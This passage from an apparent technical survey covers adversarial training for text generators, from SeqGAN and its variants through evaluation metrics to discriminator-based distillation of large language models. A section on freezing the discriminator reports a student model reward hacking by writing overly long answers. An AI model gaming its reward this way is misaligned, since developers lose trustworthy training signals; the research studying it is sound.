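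The folk-tune result is weaker evidence. The program recorded one pitch every 0.4 seconds and kept sequences of 32 pitches, or about 13 seconds, so it lost most of the rhythm and any longer structure. The likelihood-trained generator already had a BLEU score of 0.921, which left little room for improvement. Yu and colleagues reported no listening test to show whether the tunes sounded better.

### Keeping the two networks in balance

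SeqGAN's stability depended on how often the program updated each network. When Yu and colleagues made many more generator updates than discriminator updates, the loss fell quickly at first. The discriminator then fell behind the generator, and its scores became misleading.

In the melody example, the discriminator trained against the original generator scores G at 0.833 and C at 0.357. If these scores never change, the best policy is to end every melody on G, although half the real ones end on C. Retraining the discriminator corrects this. Once the generator ends on G 80% of the time, the ideal scores become 0.385 for G and 0.714 for C, so ending on C now earns the higher reward. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that training a generator for too long without updating its discriminator causes this kind of collapse.

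Training the discriminator for more epochs made SeqGAN more stable. SeqGAN learned steadily when the discriminator was retrained immediately after each generator update. Using several fresh sets of generated sequences in each round of discriminator training improved the results further.

A discriminator can also become too strong. SeqGAN multiplies the gradient by the discriminator's score, so scores close to zero produce almost no update. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three generated sentences that receive scores of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰. A milder discriminator might rank them in the same order but score them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which would produce a useful update.

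Rescaling the rewards solves part of the problem. GRPO's normalisation would turn the three tiny scores into advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, which are large enough to learn from but don't distinguish the last two sentences. Taking logarithms first gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22, which preserves all three ranks. But the ranking may be unreliable, because once the discriminator correctly rejects every generated sequence, its loss is close to zero and further training teaches it little about which ones are better.

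Arjovsky and Bottou studied the same problem in image generators. They froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it, which sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. With the −ln(1 − D) reward, the generator's gradient then shrank by up to five orders of magnitude. With ln D, the gradient grew and became noisier, and updates using it made the images clearly worse. These results are for gradients calculated through the discriminator. The policy gradient uses only the discriminator's scores, so the proofs do not apply directly, but nearly uniform scores still give the generator little to learn from.

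Weak pre-training causes the same failure. When Yu and colleagues stopped likelihood training after 20 epochs, long before it had converged, the discriminator easily rejected everything the generator produced, so almost every token received the same low reward. Adversarial training was slow and unstable.

The theory assumes that the discriminator is ideal for the current generator, but in practice a discriminator that separates real from generated sequences too easily gives the generator little guidance. Developers should therefore track the spread of rewards among generated sequences as well as the discriminator's accuracy, because high accuracy does little harm if the rewards still differ meaningfully.

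### The variants of 2017 and 2018

SeqGAN's results prompted many variants, although later comparisons cast doubt on whether these beat likelihood training. One variant, ORGAN, mixed the discriminator's score with a hand-written reward. Four others changed the discriminator's reward or how the generator used it.

*Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduces MaliGAN, which uses D/(1 − D) as the reward. For an ideal discriminator this is p/π, so the expected update is Σ π (p/π) ∇ln π = Σ p ∇ln π. This is the maximum-likelihood gradient, estimated from generated sequences instead of real ones, so the update is meant to reduce KL(p‖π), which penalises omissions heavily. In the melody example, C has a weight of 0.56 and G a weight of 5. Rare samples with large weights make the estimate noisy, so the program divides each weight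 by the batch total and subtracts a baseline. The update then depends on how the samples compare with each other, even if they all score low. MaliGAN still cannot teach the generator a kind of sequence that never appears among its samples. A fuller version takes the opening of a real sentence, samples several endings and compares them, gradually shortening the opening as MIXER did. On news sentences, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, was 138.2 for likelihood training, 125.3 for the basic method and 123.8 for the fuller one. Unlike the oracle loss, perplexity also gets worse when a generator leaves out kinds of sequence that occur in real text.

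*Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced RankGAN, which replaces the real-or-generated classifier with a network that ranks sentences. The network measures how similar each sentence is to a human-written reference, then uses a softmax to turn the similarities into shares. If a generated sentence has a similarity of 0.6, a competing human one has 0.8 and the program multiplies both by 5 before the softmax, the generated sentence receives a reward of e³/(e³ + e⁴) = 0.27. Similarity cannot fall below −1, so the reward cannot shrink to values like 10⁻²⁰ unless the multiplier is very large. RankGAN reduced the oracle loss to 8.247. On Chinese poems, human raters gave it an average score of 4.52, against 3.58 for SeqGAN and 6.69 for human poets. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.812, higher than the 0.746 that Yu and colleagues had measured for real poems. Since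 the raters clearly preferred the human poems, BLEU had evidently stopped tracking quality at this level.

LeakGAN, from Guo and colleagues, gives the generator the discriminator's internal features as well as its final score. At every step, a "manager" network takes the features for the text so far and outputs a direction in which they should move. A "worker" network chooses the next word and is rewarded when the features move that way over the following steps. The method also replaces raw scores with ranks, so the rewards in a batch of four are about 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002 from best to worst, however small the original scores were. After every 15 epochs of adversarial training, the program can add one epoch of likelihood training to limit mode collapse.

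LeakGAN's oracle loss was 7.038 for sequences of 20 tokens. For 40 tokens it was 7.191, against 10.310 for SeqGAN and 4.071 for real data. In a human test, 62 readers took 55% of LeakGAN's news sentences for real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of the real ones. These gains are large, but the adversarial reward may not explain all of them. LeakGAN was already ahead after pre-training, which suggests that its architecture helped. Guo and colleagues also used a lower temperature for generation than for training, which sharpens the distribution and can reduce the oracle loss by itself. The human test did not include a likelihood-trained model. Lu and colleagues later found that LeakGAN made long text more reliable but introduced other kinds of mode collapse.

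*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) changed the task to filling in blanks. The generator receives a text with words removed and writes the missing ones. The discriminator scores each word separately and also receives the text with its blanks. Without the blanked text, it would be unclear which "director" is wrong in a phrase such as "the director director guided the series". The reward for each word is ln D, where D is the discriminator's score for that word. The update for a word also counts the discounted rewards of the words after it, so the method needs no completions. A learned critic supplies the baseline, which reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of ten. Training used three discriminator updates for each generator update.

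Fedus and colleagues tested the method by having MaskGAN and a likelihood-trained version of the same network write whole passages from scratch. On 40-word film reviews, raters preferred MaskGAN in 44% of comparisons and the likelihood-trained version in 18%, with no preference in the rest. On 20-word news extracts, the margin was smaller, 35% to 26%. MaskGAN beat SeqGAN by only 37% to 32% on the same extracts, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 ratings.

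MaskGAN's samples were also slightly less varied, with 88.2% of four-word sequences distinct, compared with 92.6% under likelihood training. The final model's perplexity on real text was 400, up from between 55 and 106 for the likelihood-trained models it started from. It was much worse at predicting real text, even though people preferred the passages it wrote. This fits the theory for ln D, which penalises implausible output heavily and omissions only lightly.

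## Measuring quality and variety together

A generator can write better individual texts while leaving out much of what real text contains, as MaskGAN appears to have done. Even a generator that only repeated one excellent sentence would rank first on some widely used scores.

One of these scores is BLEU against a corpus. Researchers who build text GANs (text generators trained against a discriminator) often use a whole collection of real sentences as the references. A generator that repeats one sentence gets a perfect score if every short run of words in that sentence occurs somewhere in the collection.

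SeqGAN's oracle loss has the same flaw. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) made a likelihood-trained generator repeat a single sequence and got a loss of 4.58. The real data has a loss of 5.750, so this measure ranks a generator with no variety above the real data.

### Sampling temperature

Caccia and colleagues produced this result by lowering the sampling temperature T, the number by which the program divides the logits before applying the softmax. Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these squares by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

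In this example, the real data has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator has learned them exactly. The third column of the table works like the oracle loss, and the fourth is the loss that maximum-likelihood training minimises.

| Temperature | Generator's probabilities | Loss of generated tokens under the data distribution | Loss of real tokens under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
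| 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Near 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | Grows without limit |

Lowering the temperature improves the third column even though the generator already matched the data perfectly. The fourth column gets worse because the generator gives less and less probability to tokens that occur in the data.

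Caccia and colleagues show the effect on a generator trained on news sentences. At a temperature of 2 the syntax broke down. At 1 the sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they were good and still varied. At 0 the generator always wrote the same sentence about a company's share price.

Any likelihood-trained generator can trade variety for quality without reward training if it is sampled at a lower temperature. Reward training often lowers entropy too, so comparing two generators at a temperature of 1 can favour the reward-trained one simply because its distribution is already sharper.

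### Text GANs against a tuned baseline

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU, which measures how much generated sentences resemble each other, and tested several generators on image captions. LeakGAN had a BLEU-5 score of 0.230 on test data, compared with 0.189 for likelihood training. But its Self-BLEU-5 was 0.780, compared with 0.408, so its captions were much more alike. These separate scores for quality and variety do not show whether LeakGAN was a better generator or had only traded variety for quality.

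Caccia and colleagues compared generators by sampling from each one at a series of temperatures and plotting quality against variety, which gives each generator a curve instead of a point. One generator is clearly better than another if it has higher quality at every level of variety.

They also built a strong GAN to compare with likelihood training, combining SeqGAN with techniques from later text GANs, including a learned baseline and access to the discriminator's internal features. They tried 300 configurations of this GAN and only 50 of the likelihood-trained generator.

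On the oracle's artificial sequences, the likelihood-trained generator had a loss of 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at temperature 0.4. The published losses of SeqGAN, RankGAN and LeakGAN were all above 7. Caccia and colleagues then measured variety by each generator's loss on held-out real sequences. Likelihood training beat the policy-gradient GANs across the whole curve of quality against variety.

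In the same comparison on news sentences, the likelihood-trained generator had a BLEU-5 score of 0.32 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.41 at a temperature of 0.8. LeakGAN had 0.27 and 0.51, so it was worse in both quality and variety. Likelihood training also did better when the evaluation used language models instead of BLEU. The best adversarial configurations used a very small learning rate and long pre-training, which kept them close to the likelihood solution. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

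*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion without a temperature sweep. The study searched 100 configurations of each model and retrained the best one seven times. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave sentences from a simple SeqGAN variant an average of 3.49 and those from an ordinary language model 3.37. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The GAN's samples were less useful for training another model to predict real text, which suggests that they missed more of real text's variety.

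Caccia and colleagues tested small recurrent networks that wrote news sentences, image captions or artificial sequences without a prompt. They did not test pre-trained language models or tasks such as translation, and they did not have people rate the output. Their result is strong evidence against the text GANs of that period, but we can infer little from it about rewards from people or answer checkers, which contain information that the training text may lack.

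The baseline could also have been stronger. Temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which removes too much variety from the beginnings of sentences. Caccia and colleagues got a somewhat better trade-off between quality and variety by generating many sentences and keeping only those to which the generator assigned high probability. This filtering was very slow at strict thresholds, so they used temperature for the main comparison.

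### ScratchGAN: adversarial training from a random start

If pre-training keeps a GAN close to the likelihood solution, a GAN trained without it might reach a better one. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator, ScratchGAN, without likelihood pre-training.

Its discriminator scores the text after every token, not only at the end. This helps early in training, when every complete sentence is obviously fake but some openings are more plausible than others. The reward for a token is 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's probability that the text so far is real, so it lies between −1 and 1. As in MaskGAN, each token's update also includes the discounted rewards of later tokens. Large batches reduced the noise in the policy gradient and gave the biggest single improvement. Regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator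 can fit its training examples, also helped.

The researchers judged the results by the Fréchet embedding distance. A separate network converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program fits one normal distribution to the embeddings of real sentences and another to those of generated sentences, then measures the distance between them. If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If both means were 0 but the standard deviations were 1 for real sentences and 0.2 for generated ones, the distance would be 0.64, so the measure can detect missing variety.

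On news sentences, ScratchGAN's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for an earlier SeqGAN variant without pre-training. ScratchGAN also did slightly better than likelihood training on this distance. None of 50 ScratchGAN runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

Likelihood training did better on other measures. Perplexity on real news was 42 for the likelihood-trained generator, 154 for ScratchGAN and 5,725 for a random generator. Likelihood training minimises perplexity directly, so this comparison favours it, but tests using language models trained on the samples also indicated that ScratchGAN's output was less varied. On BLEU and Self-BLEU, ScratchGAN narrowed the gap to likelihood training but did not close it.

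ScratchGAN showed that a text GAN can learn stably from random initialization, which Semeniuta and colleagues had found barely possible. Its experiments covered only single sentences and did not show that adversarial training gives better text.

### TextGAIL: adversarial training with pre-trained models

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that earlier discriminators knew too little about language to give useful rewards. They used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa, a pre-trained network for analysing text, as the discriminator. The discriminator receives a real text and a generated one for the same prompt and outputs the probability that each is the real one. The generator's reward is the probability given to its text.

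PPO updates the generator. Human-written sequences, which carry a fixed reward of 2, make up 30% of each batch at the start, and this share declines during training. Rewarding real text resembles mixing in maximum-likelihood training. On one test task, the method needed both PPO and the human-written text. Its perplexity was 14.85, but rose to 111 without PPO and 133 without the human-written text. Combining the original SeqGAN method with pre-trained models also failed, with a perplexity of 140.

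In a temperature sweep, TextGAIL had a better trade-off between quality and variety on image captions than GPT-2 fine-tuned by likelihood, but the two did not differ significantly on news sentences. TextGAIL's gains were more consistent on two tasks with prompts, writing a sentence that uses three given words and writing the ending of a short story. Human raters compared the two systems 500 times on each task.

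| Task | TextGAIL preferred | Likelihood training preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. In one story, a man's father dies in a car accident. One ending from the likelihood-trained model has the son happy that his father is alive, while one from TextGAIL has him mourning.

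These results are the best evidence from that period that a discriminator can improve on likelihood training, and they come from tasks with prompts, which Caccia and colleagues did not test. But the human comparison used only one sampling setting for the baseline, a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A different setting might have narrowed the gap.

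TextGAIL also used a second pre-trained model, RoBERTa, as its discriminator. In a separate story test by Wu and colleagues, the discriminator chose the correct ending 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the likelihood-trained GPT-2 and 51.2% for the discriminator without pre-training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from RoBERTa's pre-training rather than from adversarial training. A useful control would be to generate several endings with the likelihood-trained model and select one with a fixed RoBERTa classifier.

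### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of a set of generated sentences, each scored with the others as references. A high score means that the sentences share a lot of wording. More references give more chances of a match, so a comparison needs the same number of sentences from each generator.

Self-BLEU measures variety in wording, not in meaning. Semeniuta and colleagues simulated mode collapse by taking real sentences from only a few of a collection's topics. Self-BLEU did not detect the missing topics, but the Fréchet distance rose steeply.

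Adding BLEU as a quality measure does not solve the problem. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested a simple model that chooses each word from counts of five-word sequences. It scored 20.67 on BLEU-5 and 19.73 on Self-BLEU-5, close to the 20.73 that real text scored on both, even though its sentences were very poor.

*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports a fault in the official Self-BLEU program. The paper uses backward BLEU instead, which scores real sentences against generated ones. This score falls when the generator leaves out common phrasing.

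### Scores from language models

One score for the quality of generated text is how well a language model trained on real text predicts it. Like the oracle loss, this score rewards a generator for repeating one probable sentence. The reverse score addresses this by measuring how well a new language model, trained on the generated samples, predicts real text. If the samples never mention sport, the new model will predict sports reports badly.

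Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018) used both scores in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* and found a trade-off between fluency and variety. Some generators' samples were easier to predict than real sentences, which the researchers took as a clear sign of mode collapse. Developers can easily run this check.

The reverse score cannot separate poor quality from missing variety, because both make the samples worse training data. It also depends on the number of samples and on the language model used to compute it, and it may favour generators trained by likelihood, as that model is. It does not detect copying either, since a generator that reproduced its training set would score very well. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues checked for copying separately by searching the training set for long runs of words from the samples. They found fewer matches for ScratchGAN than for the likelihood-trained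 generator.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that can be read as the number of effectively different items in a sample. The developer chooses a function that gives each pair of items a similarity, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. The program puts the similarities of n items in an n × n matrix, divides it by n and computes its eigenvalues λ, numbers that describe how the items group together. The score is

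Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Four completely different melodies give four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4. Two pairs of identical melodies, with nothing in common between the pairs, give two nonzero eigenvalues of 1/2 and a score of 2. Three copies of one melody and one completely different melody give nonzero eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4 and a score of about 1.75.

Averaging the differences between pairs can miss repetition of this kind. Friedman and Dieng compared several molecule generators, and one ranked among the most varied by average difference but last by Vendi score. Its sample contained clusters of exact or near duplicates. In another test, sets of five human captions of the same image had an average Vendi score of 4.88 out of 5.

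Random noise also gets a high Vendi score, so the score needs to be used with a measure of quality. The score depends heavily on the similarity function too. A function that compares only pitches would treat two melodies with the same pitches but different rhythms as identical.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were. No measure ranked the sets reliably on all three. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average pairwise distance, a popular measure, did worse than both. Some results changed with the embedding model. They did not test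 longer texts or music.

### Success within k attempts

For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, so the program generates n answers, counts the c correct ones and computes the share of possible groups of k that contain a success:

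pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

The choice of k in pass@k can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 0.9 probability of solving half the problems on each attempt and never solves the others, while model B has a 0.3 probability of solving any problem on each attempt. A scores higher on pass@1 (0.45 to 0.30), but B scores higher on pass@10 (0.97 to 0.50). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the curve from 1 to 256 attempts, since reward training can raise pass@k at one end and lower it at the other.

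The best sampling temperature also depends on k, the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more useful when only one of them has to succeed. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) accounts for this by comparing models at each one's best temperature for every k.

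When k is large, pass@k counts lucky guesses as success. Random guessing on a question with four options has a pass@16 of 0.99. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability. At a threshold of 0.5, model A covers half the problems and model B none, a difference in reliability that pass@10 does not show. Neither measure accounts for variety among correct answers, so a model that always writes the same correct proof gets a perfect score.

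### Human comparison

People can judge qualities that no automatic measure captures, but Semeniuta and colleagues point out that raters usually see one sample at a time, so they cannot notice mode collapse. Comparing one output from each of two systems has the same limitation.

A developer can instead show raters ten outputs from each system for the same prompt and ask which set is more varied. Su and colleagues warn that text quality can influence these judgements and that people can assess only small sets. The developer therefore also needs an automatic measure of variety, computed on a much larger sample.

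### A test for reward training

Testing whether reward training did more than exchange variety for quality takes four steps:

1. **Tune the baseline.** The developer keeps the generator from just before reward training and samples from it at several temperatures, for example from 1.0 down to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. If the test compares training methods, both need the same data and a similar budget for choosing settings. Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds, because adversarial results vary widely between runs.
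2. **Plot quality against variety.** The developer samples both generators at a range of temperatures, with the same prompts and the same number of outputs, and compares quality at equal variety. Suppose a reward-trained melody generator has a quality score of 6.5 and a Vendi score of 20 on 100 melodies. The baseline has 6.0 and 40 at a temperature of 1, which makes reward training look useful. If the baseline has 6.6 and 25 at 0.7, it is better on both counts, and lowering the temperature would have been enough.
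3. **Keep a measure out of the reward.** As when choosing a stopping point, the quality score must be independent of the training reward. For variety, it is safer to use two measures with different blind spots, such as Self-BLEU for wording and the Vendi score on embeddings for meaning.
4. **Ask people without telling them which system is which.** The developer chooses the baseline temperature that matches the reward-trained generator's variety, fixes it before the test and shows the outputs in random order. With 300 independent judgements and no ties, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a 53% preference could easily be chance. Several ratings of the same pair are not independent, and adding more pairs is more informative than adding more raters per pair.

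## Training a discriminator reward for a large language model

TextGAIL used a pre-trained discriminator to score the output of a pre-trained generator, and its clearest gains came on tasks with prompts. From late 2025, researchers applied the same idea to much larger language models. The music system GAPT, covered in a later section, also uses a co-trained discriminator.

Much of this work concerns distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Many of the strongest models are available only through services that return text without token probabilities. A developer can still train the student to imitate the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, but needs something else, such as a discriminator, to give the student feedback on its own answers.

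### Generative adversarial distillation step by step

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) at Microsoft Research. They collected answers from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The program copies the student and adds a layer that outputs one score after the last token of an answer. This copy is the discriminator.
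2. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, the student imitates the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's.
3. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
4. GRPO turns the eight scores into advantages and updates the student, with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001).
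5. The program pairs each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer and trains the discriminator on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for two more passes through the data.

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 3 and four student answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the student's answers advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, without using the teacher's score. The discriminator's loss then pushes the four student scores down with strengths of 0.27, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.05. GRPO makes the student's best answer more probable, but the discriminator's loss pushes that answer's score down the most, so the student has to keep improving to get the same score.

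### Results and who graded them

GPT-4o graded the student's answers to 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, it wrote a reference answer, then marked both the reference and the student's answer out of ten. The reported score is the student's percentage of the combined marks, so 50 means the student and GPT-4o received equal marks. If the reference gets 8 marks, a score of 50.6 corresponds to about 8.2 marks for the student and 52.1 to about 8.7.

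| Student | Before distillation | Imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, imitation sometimes made a student worse, but GAD improved every student on every set.

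The largest student's lead of 0.4 over its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, is weak evidence that it matched the teacher. This student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the imitation-trained student. GPT-4o graded the answers under instructions to consider their level of detail, which may favour longer ones. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's score to choose which checkpoint to report, although they excluded checkpoints with unacceptably long answers.

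Human judgements support the gain over imitation. Annotators compared answers from three of the GAD students with answers from the same models before distillation and after imitation. GAD won more than half of the judgements and lost fewer than 30% in almost all of these comparisons. The annotators did not compare the students with the teacher.

Neither test measured variety. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, the GAD student concentrated on the part of the teacher's distribution that it could reproduce, while the imitation-trained student spread its probability over all the outputs. This fits the earlier result that a discriminator's log ratio only lightly penalises a generator for leaving out some of the outputs it should imitate.

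### What changed since SeqGAN

| Component | SeqGAN (2016) | GAD (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Small recurrent network trained from scratch | Pre-trained language model with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Discriminator | Convolutional network trained from scratch | Copy of the student with a scoring layer |
| Discriminator's task | Classify one sequence as real or generated | Score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt |
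| Reward | Probability between 0 and 1 | Score with no fixed limits |
| Weight of each token | Average score of completions, without a baseline | Score of the whole answer relative to its group |

Group advantages remove one of SeqGAN's weaknesses, because a set of very low scores can still produce a large update if the scores differ. The pairwise loss also makes the task easier for the discriminator, which only has to rank two answers to the same prompt and does not need one threshold that works for every prompt.

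Ye and colleagues tested the pairwise loss by replacing it with a real-or-generated classification loss like SeqGAN's. The 3-billion-parameter student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9, and its average on the other three prompt sets fell from 47.9 to 46.4, barely above the 46.2 from imitation. They did not isolate the effects of pre-training the discriminator or using group advantages.

The two networks still need to start evenly matched. Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 instead of 50.8, probably because the discriminator could easily tell its early answers from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score was 49.0, slightly below imitation alone. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered its score, by 1.1 points.

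### Freezing the discriminator

To test whether the discriminator has to keep learning, Ye and colleagues first trained a student by imitation, then trained a discriminator on the student's answers for two passes through the data and froze it. They then trained the student further, using the frozen discriminator as an ordinary reward model.

With a frozen discriminator, the student was exploiting the reward after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was co-trained. The frozen discriminator probably scored very long answers inaccurately because its training data had few of them. Co-training would soon pair such answers with the teacher's shorter ones, and the discriminator would learn to score them lower.

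This is good evidence that retraining prevents a severe form of reward hacking. It does not rule out milder forms, and the co-trained students' answers were still longer than the teacher's.

### The moving target

Every update to the student changes the answers that the discriminator is retrained on. If a fault is absent from the latest answers, the discriminator gets no further training on it, even though the student may make the same mistake again.

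In September 2026, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student answers and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The old comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no more computation. GRPO still updates the student only on fresh answers.

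An example with two possible answers, A and B, illustrates the effect. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. An ideal discriminator's score for an answer is the log of the teacher's probability of giving it divided by its share of the student answers in the training data, plus a constant. If those student answers are all fresh, the scores without the constant are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for B, a gap of 2.77.

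Suppose the answers in the pool are half A and half B. The discriminator's batch then contains 35% A and 65% B. The scores become ln(0.8/0.35) = 0.83 and ln(0.2/0.65) = −1.18, so the gap falls to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores change less in response to the student's latest shift.

GRPO would cancel this change, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for either gap. The pool can affect the student's update when a group has at least three different scores. Suppose the teacher gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the student gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the mixed batch contains them in proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For a group with one of each answer, the pool changes the advantages from 1.22, 0 and −1.22 to 1.14, 0.15 and −1.29, which gives the middle answer a small push upwards.

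Ma and colleagues tested the pool on a Qwen and a Llama student, with three other language models as judges. The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD. It scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these results share prompts and come from only three training runs per student and method. The same experiments also provide a separate check on standard GAD, which beat imitation by 0.1 to 2.4 points on average, depending on the student and judge.

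In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it. Its accuracy on fresh answers averaged about 90% in both runs. The student improved even though the discriminator could recognise most of its answers, because GRPO needs only useful differences among the student's own answers.

An earlier project, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, also reused old negatives. Its generator plants errors in correct mathematical steps, and its rating model learns to detect them. To prevent forgetting, the rating model trains on errors from both current and past generators. Other models were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate when guided by this rating model than when guided by its strongest competitor.

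### When the student's answers score alike

The discriminator is trained to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO requires it to distinguish the student's answers from each other. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these aims can conflict. For a given mean student score, the average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 3, the loss is 0.127 when two student answers both score 1, but 0.181 when they score 0 and 2.

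In a complete GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a reward standard deviation below 15% of the overall standard deviation at the same training step. This share barely changed during training. GRPO magnifies the small reward differences in these groups, including any noise.

Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the sorted scores in each group towards fixed distances from the group's mean. For a group of four, the targets are 0.32 and 1.15 above the mean and the same distances below it. They then raise the size of each normalised reward to a power greater than 1, which exaggerates large differences. Fewer than 2% of groups still had flat scores, and each of these consisted of eight identical answers. The method also scored higher than GAD. However, spreading the scores helps only if the discriminator has ranked the answers correctly.

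A student that starts far behind its teacher may have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), GAD improved the student less than other methods that train on the student's own answers. The paper suggests that the discriminator soon separated the student's answers from the teacher's so easily that its scores barely differed from one student answer to another. SeqGAN had failed the same way after weak pre-training.

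In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether distillation needs adversarial training. They collect one answer per prompt from the untrained student and pair it with the teacher's. After a short imitation stage, they use DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own old ones. The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, ran ten times faster and used 27% less peak memory.

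SODA's results suggest that much of GAD's benefit comes from showing the student its own typical mistakes, which does not require a discriminator. Ma and colleagues did not compare their improved version of GAD with SODA, so it is unclear whether the pool is worth the extra computation.

### Rewards from expert reasoning

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator on worked solutions written by people or language models, then used its logit as the reward for GRPO.

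A discriminator trained only to separate expert solutions from the student's learned to tell them apart by style. With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 31% of a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 56% when the researchers moved student solutions that reached the expert's final answer to the positive examples, leaving only student solutions with other answers as negatives. Adding expert solutions with planted errors to the negatives raised accuracy by at most two more points, but made the reward better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

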